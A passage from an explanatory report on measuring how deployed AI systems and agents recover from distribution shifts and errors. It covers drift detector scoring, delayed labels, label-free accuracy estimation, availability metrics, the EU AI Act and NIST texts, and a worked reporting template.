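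Agents that recovered from a deviation succeeded more often, but most still failed. Zhang and colleagues compared runs that had deviated, matching them by task, type of instruction, time of the deviation and progress up to that point. Agents that returned to a valid route within three decisions succeeded in 25.9% of runs, compared with 12.8% for the rest. The agents were not assigned to recover at random, so easier errors may explain part of the difference. Of the 1,301 runs in which the agent recovered from every deviation, only 408 succeeded.

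Recovery rates can rank agents in a misleading order. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64%, but returned to a valid route after only 56% of its deviations. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller model, returned after 79% of its deviations but succeeded in 10% of tasks. The smaller model deviated on about half its steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol deviated on about an eighth, so the smaller model's deviations may have included many trivial ones. To compare recovery fairly, a tester could place every agent on the same wrong screen and see which ones return to a valid route.

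The speed of recovery needs similar care. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) tested a system that answers questions by searching for text over 30 steps. From step 5 onwards, an injected fault gave the system text retrieved for a different question. Because the fault persisted, it is more like a lasting shift than a lost confirmation. A monitor compared each retrieved text with what the system expected and triggered recovery measures when the mismatch stayed high. The system counted as recovered when the mismatch fell back below a limit.

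The monitor detected the problem in 79% of the 120 runs, and the system recovered in only 3% of those. The mean recovery time of 4 steps is therefore based on about three runs and leaves out more than 90 in which the system never recovered. Dividing the total time spent waiting by the number of recoveries, as for other censored recovery times, gives an estimate of more than 500 steps.

Zhang and colleagues use a score that avoids this problem. Each deviation contributes 1 divided by the number of steps to recovery, or zero if the agent never recovers, and the score is the average. In the example series, the system returned to 80% after one week, then after three weeks, then not at all, so the score would be (1 + 1/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.44. Or's system would score about 0.008. Disabling the component that limits how strongly new text affects the system raised its recovery rate to 19%. The mean recovery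 time stayed at 4 steps, but the score would rise to about 0.05. How much weight speed deserves is less certain, since Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between faster recovery and success after accounting for whether the agent recovered at all.

Or's results also show that an internal signal can return to normal when the system has not recovered. A version with no recovery measures gradually adapted to the irrelevant text, so its mismatch fell even though it had drifted away from the original question. To establish recovery, the tester therefore has to check the answers as well as the mismatch.

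### Reports of recovery in real use

All these results come from controlled tests, most of them in simulation. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public reports of people relying on recovery features in their own work. The survey covered 50 systems, including 26 coding harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop and carries out the actions it requests. Of the 128 reports found, 19 describe full recovery, 54 partial recovery and 45 failure, while 10 are unclear.

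Hapuarachchi warns that these counts are not a failure rate. For 98 of the reports, the only evidence from users is a complaint or query on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. People post there when something breaks but have little reason to when an undo command works. Language models did the initial labelling of the reports, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label against its source.

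The reports are better evidence of how recovery fails than of how often it fails. Features that restore an earlier state had the weakest record. Resuming from a saved point led to full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback did so in 1 of 15. In one case, the undo command in Aider, a coding assistant, removed a bad edit along with work the user had not yet saved to the project's history. In another, a user of Kilo Code found that reverting the main agent's edits left those of its helper agents in place. Each feature worked as its developers had built it but reversed the wrong set of changes. Logs of the agent's actions had a better record, with full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and no outright failures, because people could read them and repair the damage themselves.

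These examples involve mistakes by agents and features that restored too much or too little, not distribution shifts. They are still relevant to shifts because an operator whose agent mishandles a changed tool would use the same undo and resume commands.

None of the harnesses offered *compensation* either, which reverses an external effect with a new action, as a refund reverses a payment. Three experimental systems in the survey had tested it on benchmarks, but Hapuarachchi found no report of their use in practice. *Always-On Agents* notes that compensation requires someone to have prepared a reversing action, and some effects cannot be reversed. Of the 435 works *Always-On Agents* surveyed, 27 dealt with recovery, and none of those reported how often recovery succeeds, how much of the agent's state is lost, and how much time and computing recovery takes.

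## Measuring shifts and recovery after deployment

In a laboratory test, the tester chooses when each shift arrives, has the correct answers and can run the sequence again. The operator of a deployed system isn't told when the data change, and gets correct answers weeks later or not at all. The sequence also happens only once, so the operator can't find out how the system would have handled a later shift without the earlier ones.

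Some laboratory comparisons are still possible after deployment. An operator can keep the frozen copy running on live inputs without using its answers, and store the inputs to replay them to another model once the labels are available. A replay is less informative when the system's outputs affect what it receives next. For example, a replay can't show how spammers would have rewritten their messages to get past a different filter.

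### From the first failure to a confirmed recovery

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey, defines monitoring as detecting failures, diagnosing their causes, assessing their impact and prescribing corrections. Recovery time can be divided into similar stages.

| Stage | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Accuracy falls below the requirement | Someone or something raises the alarm |
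| Diagnosis | The alarm | The operator knows enough about the cause to choose a remedy |
| Correction | The choice of remedy | Accuracy on current data is back at the requirement |
| Confirmation | Accuracy is back at the requirement | Labels show that it has stayed there for the holding time |

Users get too many wrong answers during the first three stages. During the fourth, the operator doesn't yet know whether it is safe to send the extra staff home. The stages happen in sequence when engineers make the correction, but a system that adapts on its own may start to recover before anyone notices the failure. The stages then overlap, so adding up their durations would overstate the total time.

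Suppose each week's labels in the example series arrive two weeks late, and the operator confirms a recovery after two consecutive weeks at 80% or more.

| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure begins | Week 2 | Week 7 | Week 13 |
| Failure becomes visible | Week 4 | Week 9 | Week 15 |
| Actual accuracy in that week | 90% | 78% | 68% |
| Accuracy returns to 80% | Week 3 | Week 10 | Not by week 18 |
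| Operator can confirm the recovery | Week 6 | Week 13 | – |
| Actual accuracy in that week | 90% | 60% | – |

The operator sees the failure under A in week 4, when accuracy is already back at 90%. Rolling back to the version first deployed would then reduce accuracy to 70%. The operator confirms the recovery from B in week 13, just as C reduces accuracy to 60%.

Late labels also slow diagnosis and correction. A developer who started retraining the model in week 9 would have labels for only one week of B.

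With longer label delays, the alarm may come too late to be useful. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a detector that fires when a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, drops by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the detector fired soon after the decline began. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not fire before the simulation ended.

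Getting labels sooner doesn't always help. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) tested a rule that chooses among those three responses. On one group of data streams, cutting the label delay from 800 steps to 200 raised the rule's utility score by 2,447, while removing the delay raised it by only 1,796. On another group, removing the delay lowered the score by 21,179.

### Labels that never arrive

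A label delay that is the same for every case only makes the accuracy estimate out of date. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that the estimate becomes biased when a label's arrival depends on the model's decision or on the label's value. For instance, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends them money. Suppose its model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay, so its observed accuracy is 90%. If 240 of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the model's accuracy on all 1,000 applicants is (540 + 240) / 1,000 = 78%.

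Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check, one of the 19 challenges listed in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026). If a nurse treats a patient because the model predicts a decline, and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked.

*Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) notes that ignoring unlabelled cases generally biases the accuracy estimate unless the labels are missing completely at random. An operator can avoid the bias by checking a random sample of cases, although for the bank this would mean lending to some applicants whom the model rejected. An operator who makes only 100 checks a week could take several weeks to notice a small decline.

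### How testers score drift detectors

A *drift detector* is a program that raises an alarm when a stream of data seems to have changed. Most detectors monitor the model's error rate, which requires labels, while others monitor the inputs or the model's predictions. Testers run detectors on streams with known changes and measure the average delay before detection, the average time between false alarms and the share of changes missed.

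Some researchers judge a drift detector by retraining a classifier at every alarm and measuring the classifier's accuracy. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality* (2026) advises against relying on this. A detector that raised alarms at random might score well, because frequent retraining can improve accuracy whether or not the detector has found a real change.

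The direct measures depend on how late an alarm can be and still count. Suppose a detector raises alarms in weeks 4, 9 and 15 of the example series, each two weeks after a shift. If the tester allows a delay of four weeks, the detector has caught every shift without a false alarm. If the tester allows only one week, the same detector has missed every shift and raised three false alarms.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, combine the measures into one score:

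score = share of changes detected × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − average delay / longest delay allowed)

Repeated alarms for the same change don't count as false alarms. The detector in the example scores 1 × 1 × (1 − 2/4) = 0.5 with four weeks allowed and 0.33 with three.

A detector's results also depend on the model it monitors. Iovine and colleagues ran DDM, which detects rises in the error rate, on the same data stream with three different models. The last column shows an older combined score, which is the time between false alarms divided by the detection delay, multiplied by the share of changes detected. Times are measured in examples.

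| Model watched | Time between false alarms | Delay | Changes missed | Older score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 1,408 | 711 | 40% | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 23,130 | 358 | 80% | 14.4 |

On the older score, DDM ranked best of three detectors with naive Bayes and worst with the Hoeffding tree. It ranked best with naive Bayes, despite missing about 70% of the changes, because it almost never raised a false alarm.

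*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets with inserted changes. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, ranked first on every dataset when the input features were abruptly reordered, but its average rank was 13.1 when the labels of one class were changed and the inputs were not. SEED, which monitors errors, had an average rank of 2.7 on the first test and 1.1 on the second. But the experiment supplied every label immediately after the prediction, so detectors that monitor errors would probably do worse in most deployments.

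Cerqueira and colleagues measure detection speed as the average delay divided by the longest delay allowed, leaving out missed changes. A detector that caught one change immediately and missed nine would have a perfect speed score, which is why they advise reading this score alongside the share of changes detected. They give its range as 0 to 1, but it can exceed 1 for gradual changes because they count the delay from the start of the change and accept alarms until some time after its end.

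### Changes in the inputs that do no harm

Because late labels delay any alarm based on errors, operators often watch the inputs instead. A change in the inputs may not affect accuracy, though, because inputs can change a great deal among cases that a model gets right without causing new mistakes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies pretrained models for tabular data, describes four examples, including a dataset on bank marketing and one on hospital readmission of people with diabetes. In each, five detectors all scored a random shifted input higher than a random original one at least 90% of the time, yet accuracy fell by less than 4.84 points, the study's threshold for harm.

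That threshold depends on the size of the study's sample, not on what users need. The example system is 84% accurate in week 10, so a loss of 4.84 points would take it below its requirement.

Watching many features at once also produces false alarms. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* monitored 22 input features, and the monitor raised occasional alerts even before the simulated drift began. If each feature independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm every week, at least one would raise a false alarm in about 20% of weeks. There would be about three such weeks among the 15 in the example series when no new shift arrives, which is as many as there are real shifts.

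### Estimating accuracy without labels

A more direct approach is to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. *Confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE), a method in the open-source monitoring software NannyML, requires a classifier to be *calibrated*, which means that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. The estimated accuracy is then the average confidence:

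estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ (confidence of prediction i)

Suppose a calibrated classifier makes 600 predictions with 95% confidence and 400 with 70%. Its estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. If difficult inputs become more common and the counts change to 300 and 700, the estimate falls to 77.5%, so the operator can learn of the decline before any labels arrive.

This works only if P(y | x), the relation between inputs and correct outputs, stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as a common assumption of methods that estimate performance without labels. Suppose the classifier answers a yes-or-no question, and a new law reverses the correct answer in a fifth of cases, spread evenly over the inputs. The inputs and the classifier's confidence don't change, so the estimate stays at 85%, but the true accuracy falls to 0.8 × 85%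 + 0.2 × 15% = 71%.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which studies the monitoring of risk decisions, likewise finds that CBPE typically overestimates performance after concept drift. Overestimating is more dangerous than underestimating because the operator sees no reason to investigate.

Estimates can also be wrong under covariate shift, because a classifier may be too confident about unfamiliar inputs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a shift amplifies the biases of methods that use only the model's own outputs, and adds predictions from a second, general-purpose model to reduce this problem. For radar systems, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the mix of labels in the training data as a reference, instead of the mix the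 model currently predicts. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. An estimate that rough could not establish whether a system with 84% accuracy met an 80% requirement.

CBPE is particularly unsuitable for some systems that use test-time adaptation. Methods such as Tent update a model to make it more confident, whether or not its predictions are correct. If such a model collapsed and gave nearly every image the same label with 99% confidence, CBPE would estimate its accuracy at 99%. A sudden concentration of predictions on a few labels, which ASR uses to trigger its resets, would be a better warning sign.

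### Failure rates and availability

Engineers summarise the record of a machine that they can repair with three measures. *Mean time between failures* (MTBF) is the total time in working order divided by the number of failures. *Mean time to repair* (MTTR) is the total time out of order divided by the number of failures. *Availability* is the share of time in working order:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

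The example system meets its requirement in 8 of 18 weeks and fails three times, so its MTBF is 8/3, or 2.7 weeks, and its MTTR is 10/3, or 3.3 weeks. Its availability is 8/18, or 44%. Some engineers measure MTBF from the start of one failure to the start of the next, which would give 5.5 weeks, so a report should state the formula. The MTTR of 3.3 weeks is too low because the failure under C had not ended by week 18.

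*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes using failure rates and mean time between failures (MTBF) for AI. It defines failure as any deviation from expected performance, but applies its framework to service-status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Such data mainly show whether a service is responding, not whether its answers are right. If the example system answered every request, its outage record would show 100% availability, even though it failed its accuracy requirement in ten weeks.

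Availability based on accuracy depends heavily on the accuracy required. It would be 61% with a requirement of 75% and 33% with one of 85%. It also depends on the data. A system that matched the freshly trained reference from the first day of every shift would still be available only 67% of the time, because the reference doesn't reach 80% accuracy under C. The frequency of shifts matters too. A system that fails for three weeks after each shift is available half the time if shifts occur every six weeks, and 90% of the time if they occur every thirty.

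These averages are poor predictors when the next shift is unlike earlier ones. By the end of week 12, the example system had met its requirement in 8 of 12 weeks, and its two failures had lasted an average of two weeks. On that record, an operator would have expected the next failure to last about two weeks and the system to meet its requirement in four of the next six weeks, but it failed to meet the requirement in all six.

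Averages work better for pumps because one worn bearing is much like another and a manufacturer can collect records from thousands of pumps. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that AI performance depends much more on its environment than traditional software performance does. They also treat AI systems as "better than new" after each update, because developers intend every release to improve on the last. But some releases are worse, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

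A list of individual failures is more useful for planning than an average. If a new shift resembles A, the operator can reasonably expect a short failure. If it resembles none of the earlier shifts, the operator has little basis for a forecast.

### What the official texts require

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the EU AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of all three and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

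Article 15 requires a system's instructions for use to declare its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It sets no minimum accuracy before or after a shift, no maximum recovery time and no test for recovery. It leaves measurement methods to future work, which the Commission must encourage.

Under a law that the European Union signed on 8 July 2026, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. High-risk systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The same law gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plans that developers must make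 to monitor high-risk systems after release. The provision on this template doesn't mention recovery.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The chapter's broader description of resilience covers systems that withstand unexpected events or changes, or that maintain their functions and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. Its narrower description is the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. A system that resisted a shift without losing performance would be resilient by the broader description, but would have no loss to recover from under the narrower one.

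The chapter gives no number or test for recovery either, and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. NIST is revising the framework, and the White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in 2025. In *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners there repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* finds no widely accepted standards. For now, an organisation that wants to report recovery has to choose its own format.

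### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for the example system. The first part records the choices the tester fixes in advance, then the results for the whole run. A real report would also describe what changed in each shift and give the number of labelled inputs and a confidence interval for each result.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Classifier that adapts during use from unlabelled inputs |
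| Performance measure | Weekly accuracy on current data |
| Requirement | 80% overall, with no separate minimum for groups |
| Definition of recovery | At least 80% for two consecutive weeks, and at least 80% on the original data when the shift ends |
| Help allowed | None |
| Label delay | Two weeks |
| Sequence | A, B, C, run once in one order |
| Help used | None |
| Weeks that met the requirement | 8 of 18 (44%) |
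| Collapse below the frozen copy | None |
| Average forgetting after C | 14.3 points |

| Result by shift | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 2–6 | 7–12 | 13–18 |
| Accuracy on arrival | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Frozen copy | 70% | 62% | 55% |
| Accuracy at the end | 90% | 88% | 76% |
| Freshly trained reference | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| Time to return to 80% | 1 week | 3 weeks | More than 5 weeks (censored) |
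| Weeks below 80% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Week in which failure became visible | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Area lost against a constant 90% (point-weeks) | 30 | 64 | 124 |
| Area lost against the freshly trained reference (point-weeks) | 30 | 64 | 40 |
| Accuracy on original data at the end | 84% | 78% | 70% |
| Recovered, by the definition above | Yes | No | No |
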